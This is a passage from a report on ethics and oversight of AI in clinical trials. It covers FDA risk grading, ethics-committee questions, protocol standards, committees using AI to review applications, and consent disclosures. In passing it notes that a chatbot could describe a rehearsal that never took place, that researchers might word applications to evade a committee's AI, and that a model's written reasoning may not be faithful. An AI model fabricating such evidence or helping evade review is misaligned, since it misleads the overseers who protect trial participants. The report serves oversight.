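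Adding a doctor's review lowers the model's influence only if the doctor actually assesses the model's output. A sponsor could describe the model's influence as moderate because a doctor signs every discharge, even though the doctor nearly always agrees with the model. Researchers could measure this influence by giving doctors the same test cases with different AI outputs and counting how often their decisions change. If the decisions nearly always follow the output, the model's influence is high, even if the protocol describes it as moderate.

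The framework excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient, provided that it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. An eligibility screener can affect both safety and results, so a sponsor should not assume that the exclusion covers it, even if it looks like an efficiency tool. The framework also has no formula for combining the two scales and no pass mark for accuracy, so two sponsors could reasonably give the same use different grades.

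A larger gap is that the framework assesses whether people can trust an output, but not who should make the decision. A model could pass all seven steps and still decide by itself that a one-in-fifty risk of bleeding is acceptable for a participant. Under the framework, that output would count as well supported, although the decision belongs to the participant and her investigator. The framework also offers little guidance to hospital investigators, because it is written for sponsors who submit evidence to the FDA. Investigators can use its two scales, but they have to add their own questions about privacy, consent and values.

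### Three uses, graded

Suppose the heart-failure trial uses three AI systems. One transcribes interviews in which participants describe life on the drug, another flags patients who may be eligible, and a third recommends dose changes when new blood results arrive. The grades below are one reasonable reading of the FDA's scales, not the agency's own.

| Use and human check | Model influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Model risk |
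|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews; researchers check important passages against the recording | Low | Low | Low |
| Flagging eligible patients; the investigator examines everyone flagged | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Rejecting the other patients; nobody reviews them | High | Medium | Medium to high |
| Recommending a dose change; the investigator checks the blood results | Medium | High | High until tests show that he catches wrong recommendations |

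The transcription software gets the lowest grade because a wrong word rarely changes what happens to anyone, and people can check the recording if in doubt. That would change if the transcript became the only record of side effects. If the software turned "I've had no chest pain" into "I've had chest pain", someone would probably call the participant and find the mistake. The opposite error could leave a dangerous symptom unreported. The site can let the AI transcribe everything but should have a person listen to any passage about symptoms. The grade also doesn't cover privacy. An accurate transcription service could still send intimate recordings to an outside company.

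The screener needs two rows because it only advises on the patients it flags but decides alone about those it rejects. Wrongly flagging a patient could expose them to an unsafe drug. Wrongly rejecting one usually does less harm, because most patients can still get ordinary treatment, but it can be serious for someone with no good alternative. A site could reduce the screener's influence by having a nurse read the notes of a random sample of rejected patients and any others rejected on uncertain results. The screener would still decide most rejections alone, so the site would need good evidence that it rarely rejects eligible patients and doesn't reject some groups more than others.

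The safety of the dose recommendations depends largely on how well the investigator checks them. If the AI makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 20 wrong, an investigator who catches 15 of the errors leaves five participants on the wrong dose, while one who catches five leaves 15. The protocol would describe both as an investigator taking advice from software. A check is more likely to work if the AI bases its recommendation on something the investigator can verify, such as a potassium level above the protocol's limit. If the AI detects a subtle pattern in a month of heart monitor data, the investigator may have no independent basis for disagreeing.

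The site should test the investigator and the AI together on old or invented cases, including some with wrong recommendations, before either changes a participant's dose. Even if the AI proves more accurate, the investigator remains responsible for the dose. The choice of dose may also depend on whether the participant would accept more dizziness for a better chance of staying out of hospital.

### Training, expert advice and error testing

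WHO's 2026 report lists 12 considerations for researchers, three of which apply directly to this preparation. One is to complete training and obtain a certificate in AI-related health research, "where feasible and available". WHO is concerned that many people who now do such research are computer scientists or company employees who have never worked in health. Company developers have no equivalent of doctors' long-standing professional duty to patients, which is backed by sanctions. WHO offers online courses on research ethics and on AI, and suggests that funders could require proof of training before funding a project.

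This addresses only half the problem in a hospital trial, where the investigator probably knows research ethics but may know little about AI. Under good clinical practice, staff are separately expected to have training in the computerised systems they use. General lessons about automation bias are unlikely to be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still accepted many planted errors. Showing staff the mistakes their own system makes would probably help more.

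WHO also wants researchers to involve health experts early enough to change the design. Developers without clinical contacts could ask the health system that might benefit from the technology to introduce them to a suitable expert. WHO suggests that a health system could treat a failure to consult any experts as a reason not to use the technology. A heart-failure nurse might tell the developers of the screener that doctors at her clinic often copy "no breathlessness" from one visit's notes to the next. The developers could easily deal with this at the start, but it would be quite hard to discover later from accuracy figures, because whoever labelled the test records might have trusted the same copied words.

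The third consideration is to test for errors before research with people begins. WHO mentions two techniques. In a premortem, the team imagines that the project has failed and works out what could have caused it. In red teaming, people try to make the system fail, for instance by giving the screener notes that contradict each other or that describe a relative's heart failure instead of the patient's. WHO warns that red teaming will not find every risk. It asks for state-of-the-art tests only "as resources and capacity allow", which is realistic for a small university team but also allows a company to do very little. An investigator can reasonably adopt a firmer rule that a trial should not use a system that affects participants' safety if nobody has the resources to test it.

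Published evidence on medical AI is still limited. WHO cites a count of only 65 randomised trials of AI interventions in medical settings published between 2020 and 2022, so an investigator may find that the only evidence on a tool is the vendor's internal results.

### What the protocol should state

SPIRIT-AI is the main checklist for describing AI in a trial protocol. It extends SPIRIT, a general standard for protocols, with 15 items for trials in which AI is part of the intervention. The protocol should give the type of model and the exact version, its intended use and users, and the existing evidence for it. It should set out how staff will obtain the input data, what they will do if the data are poor or missing, and what skills they need. It should also specify the AI's output and how it will contribute to decisions.

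That last item is the most useful for telling support from substitution. "The AI will assist the cardiologist" would hardly satisfy it. A better entry would say that the cardiologist records a provisional treatment plan, then sees the AI's grading of the arteries, and gives a reason for the final plan whether or not it changed. SPIRIT-AI doesn't require this or any other order of work, so a protocol could comply by stating plainly that the AI decides alone. Other people have to judge from the protocol whether the arrangement is acceptable.

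SPIRIT-AI also recommends that researchers state how they will identify and analyse the AI's errors, or explain why they have no plan to, and state whether others can access the system or its code. WHO counts only the item on access as specifically about research ethics. That seems a little narrow, since a plan to find errors also protects participants.

DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when researchers first try an AI decision-support system on a small scale with real clinicians and patients. It is a standard for reporting these studies, not for writing protocols, but it is useful in planning because researchers can only report what they planned to record. The items to report include how users were trained, how often they followed the AI's recommendations, why they departed from them, what errors occurred, whether the system changed during the study, and how usable it was. A site that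 collected this information in a small study would learn whether its investigators ever disagree with the AI before it ran a larger trial that depended on their doing so.

Both standards apply to AI that researchers are studying. Wójcik and colleagues observe that much of the AI in trials will instead help run the trial, preparing lists of candidates or flagging safety signals, without being identified in the protocol as under evaluation. SPIRIT-AI would apply to the AI that grades arteries in TRANSFORM but not to the software that screens patients for a drug trial, even though both affect what happens to participants.

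Good clinical practice partly fills this gap. Under the European Medicines Agency's text, every protocol should generally describe how the trial will screen participants and when investigators should adjust the dose or stop the drug. In trials covered by Annex 2, the protocol should also describe and justify the operational methods, including why they are fit for purpose. These provisions don't specifically require a sponsor to disclose the use of AI, so a protocol could say "staff will pre-screen electronic records" without mentioning that a language model reads them.

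Investigators can close the rest of the gap by applying the relevant SPIRIT-AI items to any AI that affects eligibility, treatment or safety. For the heart-failure screener, a short paragraph would be enough. It would give the screener's version, the notes it reads and its error rates at a comparable hospital. It would also state that the investigator examines the full record of every flagged patient before anyone invites them, who checks the rejected patients, and how many of those patients they check.

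## What should ethics committees ask, and may they use AI themselves?

Before anyone enrols, an ethics committee has to judge whether people will really make the decisions that the protocol assigns to them. Its members don't run the software or watch investigators use it, so they rely on the protocol, the consent form and whatever else they request. A protocol may state that the investigator will review every AI recommendation, but that could mean checking each one carefully or just ticking a box, so the committee has to ask for more detail.

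### How much review a project needs

The MRCT Center's framework for American ethics committees starts with seven questions that sort projects by the level of review US rules require.

1. Is the activity research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to add to generalisable knowledge? If not, it generally needs no ethics review.
2. Does it involve living people, or private information or samples that could identify them? If not, it again generally needs no review.
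3. Will the AI help to administer the research, or is it the intervention? Administrative AI leaves the sequence here and gets a separate checklist.
4. What do the researchers know about the algorithm, including its origin, its intended use and how well it has performed in tests? If the protocol has too little detail, the committee asks for more.
5. Has anyone analysed the AI's risks, and does the protocol show it? If they are more than minimal, the full committee has to review the project.
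6. Is the research exempt under the Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research with people? Some brief, harmless behavioural experiments are, for example.
7. Does the research as a whole carry more than minimal risk? If so, it goes to the full committee. If not, it may qualify for a faster procedure.

"Minimal risk" means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.

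The heart-failure trial's dose recommender is an AI that suggests dose changes from new blood results. The full committee has to review it because it influences treatment and its errors could injure someone. The eligibility screener counts as administrative, so it leaves the sequence of questions at question 3, before the one about a risk analysis. The administrative checklist covers validation, bias, privacy, accountability and oversight, but not how a software error would affect a patient.

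The *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Large Language* from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) sets a different threshold. It exempts researchers from the extra questions only for routine uses, such as AI built into a word processor or search engine, and it counts the selection of participants as non-routine. The heart-failure team would therefore have to tell an Australian committee which of its members have the skills to assess the screener's output critically, and how they will review that output before it can affect participants.

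The Australian approach suits the screener better, given the harm a screening error can do. An American committee is free to do the same by putting questions 4 and 5 to any researcher whose AI affects eligibility, treatment or safety, whatever the AI's class.

Question 1 can also be harder to answer than it looks. Under the US definition, a hospital that tries out the screener only to improve its own recruitment may not be doing research, but it may be if it intends to publish the lessons for other hospitals.

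### Discovery, translation and deployment

A committee's questions should also depend on the AI's stage of development. The MRCT Center distinguishes three stages and loosely compares them to the phases of drug testing.

In discovery, developers gather data and build the algorithm. For the dose recommender, they might train a model on a hospital's old blood results and prescriptions. The model does not yet affect any patient's dose, so the committee mainly asks on what terms the hospital collected the data, whether the patients' consent covers this use, and whether someone could identify patients by combining the data with other records.

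At the translation stage, researchers test how well the AI works. The committee asks for a clear definition of the AI's intended use and for its rates of false positives and false negatives in people like the participants. It also asks how the researchers will show that they have reduced the risks, and whether they need the FDA's permission to test the software as a medical device. Running the dose recommender in silent mode would fit at this stage.

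In deployment, the outputs can change what happens to participants. The committee has to know who will review the outputs and when, whether the system is locked or adaptive, and whether participants should receive results that matter for their health.

The comparison with drug testing does not hold for the move between the last two stages. Expanding a small drug trial into a large one takes new supplies, new sites and usually a new protocol, whereas moving software from silent mode into use may only require changing one setting. A committee that approves a silent test should therefore state that showing the output to staff requires a new approval.

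WHO describes an ethics committee reviewing a plan to build a tool that would identify bacteria and fungi from microscope images, using a teaching collection of 25,000 pictures. The researchers planned to validate the tool in clinical settings but promised that nobody would base a clinical decision on it during the research. The committee asked how they would make sure of that. It was a good question, because a laboratory doctor who has a sick patient and can see the tool's answer will be tempted to use it.

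### Five questions about human judgement

The MRCT Center has five questions on human agency and oversight for AI that acts on participants or shapes their treatment. It does not supply model answers, so the answers below are illustrations for the dose recommender, with invented figures.

| What the committee asks | An insufficient answer | A sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the AI act unsupervised, or must a person decide or oversee before anything changes? | A physician will supervise the system. | The software cannot change a dose. An investigator looks at the blood results and enters the decision. If nobody has done so within four hours, the software pages the physician on call. |
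| Have the researchers considered how the outputs will enter clinical work and influence professionals' decisions? | The recommendation will appear in the patient's record. | The investigator records a provisional dose before seeing the recommendation. In a rehearsal on 100 old cases, investigators accepted 9 of 20 planted errors. The team has redesigned the screen and will repeat the test before enrolment. |
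| What safeguards will maintain human judgement in critical decisions? | The investigator can override the AI at any time. | The clinic allows ten minutes for each decision. Accepting a recommendation takes as much paperwork as rejecting it. A second physician checks every large increase. |
| What are the risks and expected benefits of using the AI in this trial? | The software is 95% accurate and the risk is minimal. | The protocol lists the harm from too high and too low a dose, how often each error occurred at similar hospitals, how soon a blood test would reveal it, and what participants gain over ordinary dosing. |
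| What training will staff receive? | Everyone will complete an online course on AI. | Each investigator works through 30 cases that include the software's known errors, and has to catch an agreed share of them before using it with participants. |

All five insufficient answers could be true of a clinic where the investigator approves every recommendation without reading it. A site should still have a supervising physician, an override and a training course. In a sufficient answer, the site also commits to something an outsider could check, such as a time stamp, a test result or a second signature.

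Researchers can easily evade the second question as worded by replying that they have "considered" the AI's influence on professionals. A committee would learn more by asking what they found when they tested for that influence. The rehearsal in the table went rather badly, but the answer is still sufficient because the team looked for the problem, reported it and has to solve it before anyone takes the drug.

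A well-written answer has also become weaker evidence that the researchers have thought about the question. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, reports that committees have started to receive protocols written partly by AI. Thomas Harter, who chairs one American committee, says its members noticed when protocols stopped following the usual format, and the committee now asks applicants whether they used AI. Hosseini and colleagues argue that disclosure does not solve the problem, because an application should reflect the team's own ethical planning, and a team that delegates the writing to AI can know less about the ethics of its study.

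A chatbot could write sufficient answers to all five questions in a few seconds, including a description of a rehearsal that never took place. So the committee can ask for the rehearsal data, or invite the investigator to explain without notes what he would do if the software recommended doubling a dose and he disagreed.

The MRCT Center and WHO disagree about whether a committee also needs to know how the AI reaches its answers. The MRCT Center wants committees to assess whether a protocol includes ways of explaining the AI's outputs, particularly if they may influence care. WHO thinks such explanations may be unnecessary and a poor basis for a decision, and that people can make an ethical judgement without understanding the algorithm. WHO's view seems more practical for committees with few computer scientists. For the dose recommender, they need to establish whether the investigator can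 check its advice independently, which an AI-generated explanation may not allow. The MRCT Center warns that the reasoning a language model writes out may not faithfully or completely describe how it reached its answer.

### The assessments WHO suggests

WHO lists three kinds of document that committees could require from researchers.

An ethics committee should first ask for a risk assessment that assigns the project a risk class and explains why. WHO adds that the committee could insist on an independent assessment. That would be expensive for a university team, but it makes sense when only the seller has assessed a product.

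Impact assessments cover longer-term effects. An equity assessment would examine bias and whether the benefits will reach the people who took the risks. An environmental assessment would estimate the AI's carbon emissions and water use if health systems adopted it widely. WHO also counts researchers' internal evaluations as impact assessments. These will often be the most useful part for a trial, since they may contain the error rates that the protocol leaves out.

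A data set assessment covers the data developers used to train and validate the AI, and the results of any tests for bias. If they trained the dose recommender almost entirely on data from patients with healthy kidneys, the committee should learn that from this assessment.

The study of depression in adolescents' voices shows what such a document could add. According to WHO, the committee asked who would own the diagnostic tool, what would happen to the recordings, and whether the company analysing them could use the results. These were reasonable questions, but WHO suggests that the committee could also have asked what evidence supported the hypothesis, whether the sample was large enough, and how far the results would apply to other people. All the participants already had a diagnosis, so the study could not show how often the tool would wrongly label a healthy teenager as depressed. A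 data set assessment would have made this limitation hard to miss.

WHO also suggests that committees might ask for more evidence, such as a small proof-of-concept study, before they approve research on a new model. It cites a randomised trial in which AI predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, yet mortality and length of hospital stay did not change. Testing the model's accuracy on old records would not have shown whether patients benefited, so the committee needs to ask what anyone will do differently in response to the AI's output.

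### What a committee can do with the answers

A committee that dislikes an answer has several options short of refusing the trial.

The ethics committee can request changes. If the dose recommendation appears above the blood results, the committee can ask the sponsor to reverse the order. If the protocol doesn't cover what happens when the AI gives no recommendation, the committee can ask for a rule.

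The committee can approve the trial with conditions. For example, it might let the investigators use the dose recommender for only the first 20 participants, with a pharmacist checking every decision, and then require them to report how often they rejected its advice and why. Such conditions suit plans that look sound but that nobody has tried in a busy clinic.

An ethics committee can require re-review when the AI system changes. The MRCT Center wants the committee to agree in advance with the sponsor or lead investigator on what would trigger re-review, and on when the site must go back to an earlier version that performed acceptably. For an adaptive system, the committee should also ask how far it is allowed to adapt and when the developers plan to retrain it.

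If every security patch needs a formal amendment, the committee will soon be approving amendments without reading them. A workable rule might be that the site reports minor changes once a year, but that a new model version, a new type of input data or an error rate above an agreed limit needs approval first.

The committee can also refuse approval. The framework barely covers refusal, but under good clinical practice no one may enrol without the committee's approval. Refusal would be right if the vendor would not disclose how the dose recommender performs in patients with weak kidneys, the trial planned to enrol such patients, and the investigators had no independent way to check the doses. The committee can still tell the sponsor that it would approve the same trial with physicians setting the doses.

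### What committees do not see

These powers apply only to research that reaches a committee in time, and much AI research does not. In the United States, studies that use only de-identified health records fall outside the federal rules on research with human participants. Switzerland and the European Union have similar gaps for anonymised data, according to WHO, while India requires review for the use of health data sets. Companies may also treat algorithm testing as product improvement and never ask a committee whether it counts as research.

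WHO gives the example of a study, not involving AI, in which Facebook altered users' news feeds to see whether this changed the emotions they expressed. Facebook said it had reviewed the study internally. Cornell University, whose researchers took part, decided that its own committee did not need to review the study because Facebook had already collected the data and the researchers were only analysing them. No independent committee considered the users before the experiment began.

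When committees do review a project, they often do so too early to see the main risks. They must decide before the research starts, but bias may appear only once the AI is used with real patients, and researchers may later use the same data to test ideas that were not in the application. International guidelines call for continuing review during a study, but WHO finds that committees often neglect it because they lack the resources.

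Committees may also lack expertise. Many members are volunteers with little time, training in AI may not be available, and committees often have no money to consult outside specialists. Computer scientists new to health research may also describe their projects in ways that committees struggle to assess. WHO warns that under this pressure review can become a box-ticking exercise. The five questions help only if someone on the committee can tell a substantive answer from one that merely sounds good. For most of the questions, this requires knowing how a clinic works more than how a neural network works.

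Under the Common Rule, American committees also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as research risks within their responsibility. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, who quote this rule in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, report a growing view among researchers and bioethicists that it restricts committees too much, since research often affects whole communities in ways that a committee cannot in good conscience ignore.

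The sentence is hard to reconcile with WHO's impact assessments. An American committee could read an estimate of the water that hospitals would use if they all adopted the dose recommender, but it would have trouble justifying a refusal on that ground. It can still act if the screener rejects eligible patients from one ethnic group, because that is unfair selection in this trial rather than a long-range effect of its findings. The restriction also has some merit. WHO thinks that policy-makers may be better placed than committees to address the wider effects of a technology, and a committee reviewing a heart-failure trial has no particular authority to decide how much water AI should use.

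### Specialised committees and shared oversight

WHO proposes a specialised committee for AI research. A country with relatively little such research could set up a single national committee, or share a regional one with its neighbours, so that expertise builds up in one place. But a distant committee might understand the software well and not know that the investigator at one hospital sees 40 patients a day. It would be sensible for the specialised committee to examine the AI and the local committee to examine whether staff have the time and authority to question it.

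More broadly, WHO proposes sharing oversight among the organisations that deal with a project at different stages. Funders could require applicants to identify AI risks and complete ethics training before they receive money. Data access committees, which decide who may use a collection of data, could examine studies that are exempt from ethics review. Journals and regulators could later check whether researchers dealt with the risks.

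New Zealand's national health service has a body of this kind, an AI governance group that considers requests to develop, validate or introduce AI tools. Its checklist includes technical, legal, ethical, clinical, consumer and Māori perspectives. The group considered an idea for an algorithm to predict which patients would die within six months, which is one of the conditions for assisted dying in New Zealand. The algorithm looked feasible and potentially accurate, but the group raised problems with introducing it, including who would see the prediction, how it might affect the patient's care, and whether clinicians would come to rely on it without noticing. A review of accuracy alone would have missed these problems.

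An alternative is to widen ethics committees' mandate to include the exempt studies. The objection is that AI lets people do research quickly and without much training, so a volunteer committee that is already behind would have to read far more applications. WHO accepts this objection and concludes that a wider mandate "may overwhelm a well established and carefully calibrated oversight process".

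Shared oversight also has weaknesses. Data access committees have no widely accepted framework, and they too can overlook harm to groups. Some funders care more about returns than ethics. When several bodies are involved, researchers may look for the most lenient one, or each body may assume that another has checked.

Still, the objection about volume concerns studies that committees don't currently review. A committee should still ask how investigators will use AI in a drug trial already on its agenda, since this adds only a few questions to the review and requires no new mandate.

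### How well AI reviews protocols

Overloaded committees have reason to want help from AI. Joel Seah, a bioethicist quoted by Kusterbeck, notes that some American review offices consist of one person. In November 2025 he said committees were not yet using generative AI in their reviews. By July 2026 WHO thought some committee members were probably already using commercial chatbots.

The easiest task to hand over to AI is finding information in a document. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could accurately and consistently identify a study's aims, its design, and the risks and benefits for participants from Japanese-language protocols and consent forms. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues,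 2026) used a language model that retrieves relevant passages to work out what consent forms allow researchers to do with trial data later. A person can check the answers to both tasks against the text, and neither task involves deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Hosseini and colleagues describe a test at the University of Pittsburgh in which researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to screen animal research proposals for common mistakes. Precision averaged 80% or higher, meaning that at least four in five of the mistakes the models flagged were real. Precision does not measure how many mistakes they missed. The models had trouble with information in tables, including the classification of animals' pain and distress, which is an important part of an animal protocol. Human experts reviewed every proposal afterwards.

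Results are weaker for ethical questions. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ten review cases to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard. Hosseini and colleagues report that the chatbots recognised vulnerable groups and conflicts of interest and suggested corrections, but that their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and that the study did not evaluate the quality of their advice. WHO cites work by the same two researchers on four language models. With suitable prompts, the models gave appropriate information about informed consent, but they were worse at judging whether a placebo group was acceptable and at identifying risks to participants and ways to reduce them.

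Products sold or shared for this purpose are not necessarily better. Hosseini and colleagues summarise a preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues, in which only four of 42 customised AI tools for preparing ethics applications had been trained specifically for such work, one of them on a single approved consent form. Only five could describe what a review board does, which research it usually reviews and what informed consent requires.

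The chatbots in the ten-case study are now several generations old, and current models would probably find far more of the risks. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compared three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with human experts in rating 160 research abstracts. The models agreed well with one another and moderately with the experts on overall quality, but were markedly less reliable on the more subjective criteria. Rating abstracts is different from ethics review, and these models also have successors, so this is only a hint that models' judgement lags behind their ability to find information.

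The same study suggests averaging an AI's rating with those of human reviewers. It relies on the Spearman–Brown formula, under which the average of *k* judges has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) if each has a reliability of *r*. With *r* at 0.5, two judges reach 0.67 and three reach 0.75. The formula assumes that the added judge is as reliable as the others and measures the same thing, which is doubtful for the subjective criteria that matter most in ethics. Reliability also means only consistency, and three judges can consistently overlook the same danger. A committee should not work by averaging anyway, because one member who knows the local clinic may rightly change everyone else's mind.

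Even a much better model would be difficult to test on the central questions. Researchers can count the missing pages an AI finds, but to score its view on whether a placebo is acceptable, they need a correct answer, and they usually use a committee's decision instead. Committees reviewing without AI differ from one another and from their own past decisions, so a model that agreed with one committee might simply have learned that committee's habits.

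### A first pass, or a decision?

Supporters want AI to do a first review of applications. Mann and colleagues propose that a committee adapt a language model to its own documents, policies and past decisions. The model would check applications for completeness, flag possible ethical problems, draft a preliminary review and compare it with earlier rulings. This could shorten delays, make decisions more consistent and leave members more time for difficult questions. The extra time is the strongest argument, since WHO's complaint about box-ticking suggests that many committees now have little time for deliberation.

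Opponents reply that deliberation is the committee's main work and can't be handed over to AI. WHO points out that committees improve studies by talking among themselves and with researchers, and says that AI should not replace this. For example, an investigator who has to explain to a retired teacher on the committee why the trial needs a placebo may come away with a better design as well as a verdict.

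There are also practical objections to committees using AI. An application may identify a clinic or tribal community that the published paper would leave out to protect participants, and a commercial chatbot might retain that information. A committee can run a model on its institution's own computers, but this requires technical staff, which could use up the savings. Researchers could use AI to find wording that the committee's AI would not flag. Seah argues that doctors have medical training with which to question an AI's diagnosis, but many committee members are scientists, lawyers or lay people without formal training in ethics, and may find it hard to question an AI's ethical analysis.

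Whether an AI's first pass supports or replaces the committee's judgement depends largely on what happens to the applications it does not flag. Suppose 20 of 200 applications have a serious ethical problem and the AI finds 16. If members read all 200 and add the AI's warnings to their own, they may still find the other four. If they discuss only what the AI flags, those four go through without anyone having considered the problem.

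Hosseini and colleagues argue that people must be *in charge*, so that others can hold them accountable for the result, and that it is not enough for them to be "in the loop", meaning somewhere in the process. Their evidence is that journals have had to retract papers produced with AI, including one with an absurd AI-generated picture of a rat, although authors, editors, peer reviewers and copy editors were all in the loop and any of them could have stopped publication. Bad protocols are more dangerous because committees do not publish them, so outsiders cannot spot a mistake before it hurts someone.

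People in charge also make mistakes. Ellen Roche died after inhaling hexamethonium in a study at Johns Hopkins University. US government investigators found that an inadequate search of earlier literature on the drug's risks was partly to blame, and both the researcher and the review board shared responsibility. No AI was involved. A good AI search might have found the missing papers, but a bad one might have reassured everybody that there were none. This is a reason to use AI as an extra check on a person's search, and not to rely on AI alone.

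Hosseini and colleagues propose similar rules. AI should have no vote and should not count towards a quorum, the minimum number of members for a valid decision. A person should decide whether an application qualifies for the faster procedure, and AI could then check that the required parts are there. For substantive review, the committee should use AI *after* the members have finished, to look for issues they overlooked and inconsistencies with earlier decisions.

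Using AI last does not remove automation bias, as the tissue-sample experiment showed. Consistency with earlier decisions can also mislead if those decisions were too lax. But AI used last can hardly narrow the discussion before it starts, which is the main danger when everyone reads an AI summary before the meeting.

A committee that uses AI should be able to answer the five questions it puts to investigators. It should know which of its decisions the AI can influence and how members will see the output. It can also test itself by giving members, without warning, an old application with a known flaw and an AI review that misses the flaw, then seeing whether anyone objects.

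## What are participants owed when AI is used?

To decide whether to join the heart-failure trial, the woman of 71 needs to know what the AI could change about her treatment, who checks it, how often it goes wrong and what happens to her data. An ethics committee can make researchers tell participants about AI, but the sentence "this study uses artificial intelligence" would not help her much.

### Telling participants about the AI

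WHO thinks researchers should always tell participants if AI has a central role in a study, in language a lay person can follow. They may also need to disclose its risks and benefits, its known or expected error rate, which companies helped to develop it, and whether those companies will receive any data. For the dose recommender, the consent form might use wording like this, with illustrative figures:

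| What she needs to know | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| That the trial uses AI | After each blood test, an artificial intelligence (AI) program will suggest whether to change your dose. |
| What the AI influences | Its suggestion can affect how much of the study drug you take. It does not affect your other medicines. |
| Who reviews it | A study doctor looks at your blood results and decides. The program cannot change your dose. |
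| Its known errors | In tests, 20 of every 1,000 suggestions were wrong, and doctors missed 10 of the 20. Errors were more common in people with weak kidneys. |
| Who receives her data | The company that makes the program receives your blood results, with a code in place of your name. |
| What nobody can erase | If you leave, we keep the results we already have. If you let the company train its program on them, it cannot take them out again. |

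The row on errors includes those the doctors missed, because those are the errors that would affect a participant. Without the number of missed errors, the promise that a doctor decides could reassure her too much.

The form does not explain how the program arrives at a dose, and WHO thinks consent need not cover this. WHO compares AI with the many medicines and vaccines that researchers ethically test without fully understanding how they work. Even if researchers can explain an algorithm, the explanation may not affect a participant's decision. WHO does suggest telling participants what type of model the system uses and how it generally works. This is probably less useful than the error rate, since few patients would change their minds on learning that a program uses deep learning.

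A participant may want to know why her dose has gone up, and the investigator should be able to explain the increase from her blood results.

### Data after withdrawal

A participant can leave a trial at any time, but she may not be able to have her data deleted. The MRCT Center wants ethics committees to check that people understand this before they join. Researchers usually have a good reason to keep data they have already collected. If they deleted the results of everyone who left because of side effects, the drug would look safer than it is.

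Training a model on a participant's data creates a further problem. Screening her notes with a locked model doesn't change the model, so deleting any stored copies is enough to remove her data. Training does change the model, and the MRCT Center warns that nobody can remove data from an algorithm afterwards. A developer could retrain the model without her records, but is unlikely to do so for one person. WHO adds that a large language model might later disclose sensitive information from the study. The simplest protection is to forbid the vendor to train on participants' data, or to ask for separate permission that a participant can refuse and still join the trial.

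Removing names may not be enough to keep participants anonymous. WHO describes a researcher in New Zealand who removed the identifying details from a collection of chest X-rays and made it available to researchers worldwide. A later project showed that individual X-rays could be linked, so someone with a named X-ray of a patient might have been able to find that patient in the collection. The hosting platforms were asked to remove the collection, but removal would not have recalled copies already downloaded.

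### What 114 consent forms disclosed

Most consent forms for AI trials leave out much of this information. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, searched the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov on 21 June 2025 for trials that reported using AI. They chose this registry because others do not publish consent documents. Two reviewers screened the records independently, and 114 trials had a usable consent document.

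The team scored each trial's AI-related risk from 1 to 3 on four dimensions: how autonomous the AI was, how far the trial departed from standard care, how much the AI interacted with patients, and how much clinical harm it could do. The median total was 5, close to the minimum of 4. The team classed 62 trials as low risk, 49 as medium and only three as high.

| Finding | Consent forms (of 114) |
|---|---|
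| Did not disclose the AI's type or use | 66 (58%) |
| Did not mention risks | 21 (18%) |
| Did not mention benefits | 13 (11%) |
| Did not cover future use of the data | 52 (46%) |
| Did not cover what happens to data after withdrawal | 51 (45%) |
| Let participants choose what happens to data after withdrawal | 4 (4%) |
| Met the limits for both length and readability | 16 (14%) |

The first figure combines the type of AI with its use, so it does not mean that 58% of the forms concealed the AI. But only 34 registry entries lacked the same information, so in at least 32 trials the researchers had described the AI to the registry and not to the participants.

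The forms covered errors especially poorly. Only three mentioned operational or technical risks, although some warnings about a wrong diagnosis may have counted as clinical risks instead. Another 42 stated that there were no additional risks, which may have been true of some low-risk studies.

A form counted as readable if it scored below 13 on the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. The formula is 1.043 × √(30 × long words ÷ sentences) + 3.13, where a long word has at least three syllables. A score of 13 corresponds to about three long words per sentence, and the term "artificial intelligence" contains two. The forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. Thirteen forms included a picture or diagram, but only one of these explained what the AI did.

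Su and colleagues propose minimum requirements for consent forms. The form should describe the AI's type, role and autonomy, and any departure from standard care. It should present risks as prominently as benefits and state what researchers don't yet know. It should take about ten minutes to read and include a visual aid that researchers have tested for comprehension. Participants should learn who can see their data and be able to choose what happens to it if they withdraw. They should also get updates if the AI changes during the trial.

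Four experts gave their highest marks to the proposals about data and their lowest to those about readability. The list would improve most of the 114 forms, but it doesn't specifically require researchers to say who reviews the AI's output or whether a participant can decline the AI and stay in the trial.

The analysis is limited because the registry's documents may differ from the forms that participants signed, staff may have explained more in conversation, and nobody tested what participants understood. The search would also miss any drug trial that used AI to find patients if the investigators didn't report this to the registry.

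Longer disclosures also make forms harder to read, so researchers have to leave something out. The MRCT Center asks whether they could appropriately omit, for example, a fixed algorithm in a device's software that the research does not modify. Many patients might object. Su and colleagues cite an American survey in which more than 80% of people wanted to know whenever AI was used in their care, whatever the risk. A reasonable compromise would be to describe AI that affects eligibility, treatment or safety in the main text and list the rest on a separate page.

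### Consent by chatbot

A chatbot could explain all this whenever suits the participant, provided she knows it is a chatbot. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) suggests that the consent form state plainly that participants will chat with an AI system, not a human. Researchers who want to conceal this need explicit approval from an ethics committee.

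WHO cites one study of a consent chatbot, *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (Savage, LoTempio and colleagues, 2023), which let families with undiagnosed, probably genetic conditions choose between the chatbot and a conversation with staff. The median session lasted 44 minutes with the chatbot, including breaks, and 76 minutes with staff. The median time from referral to completed consent was 5 days with the chatbot and 16 with staff. The 76-minute figure came from 28 video calls and excluded the in-person conversations, although WHO describes the comparison as in-person consent.

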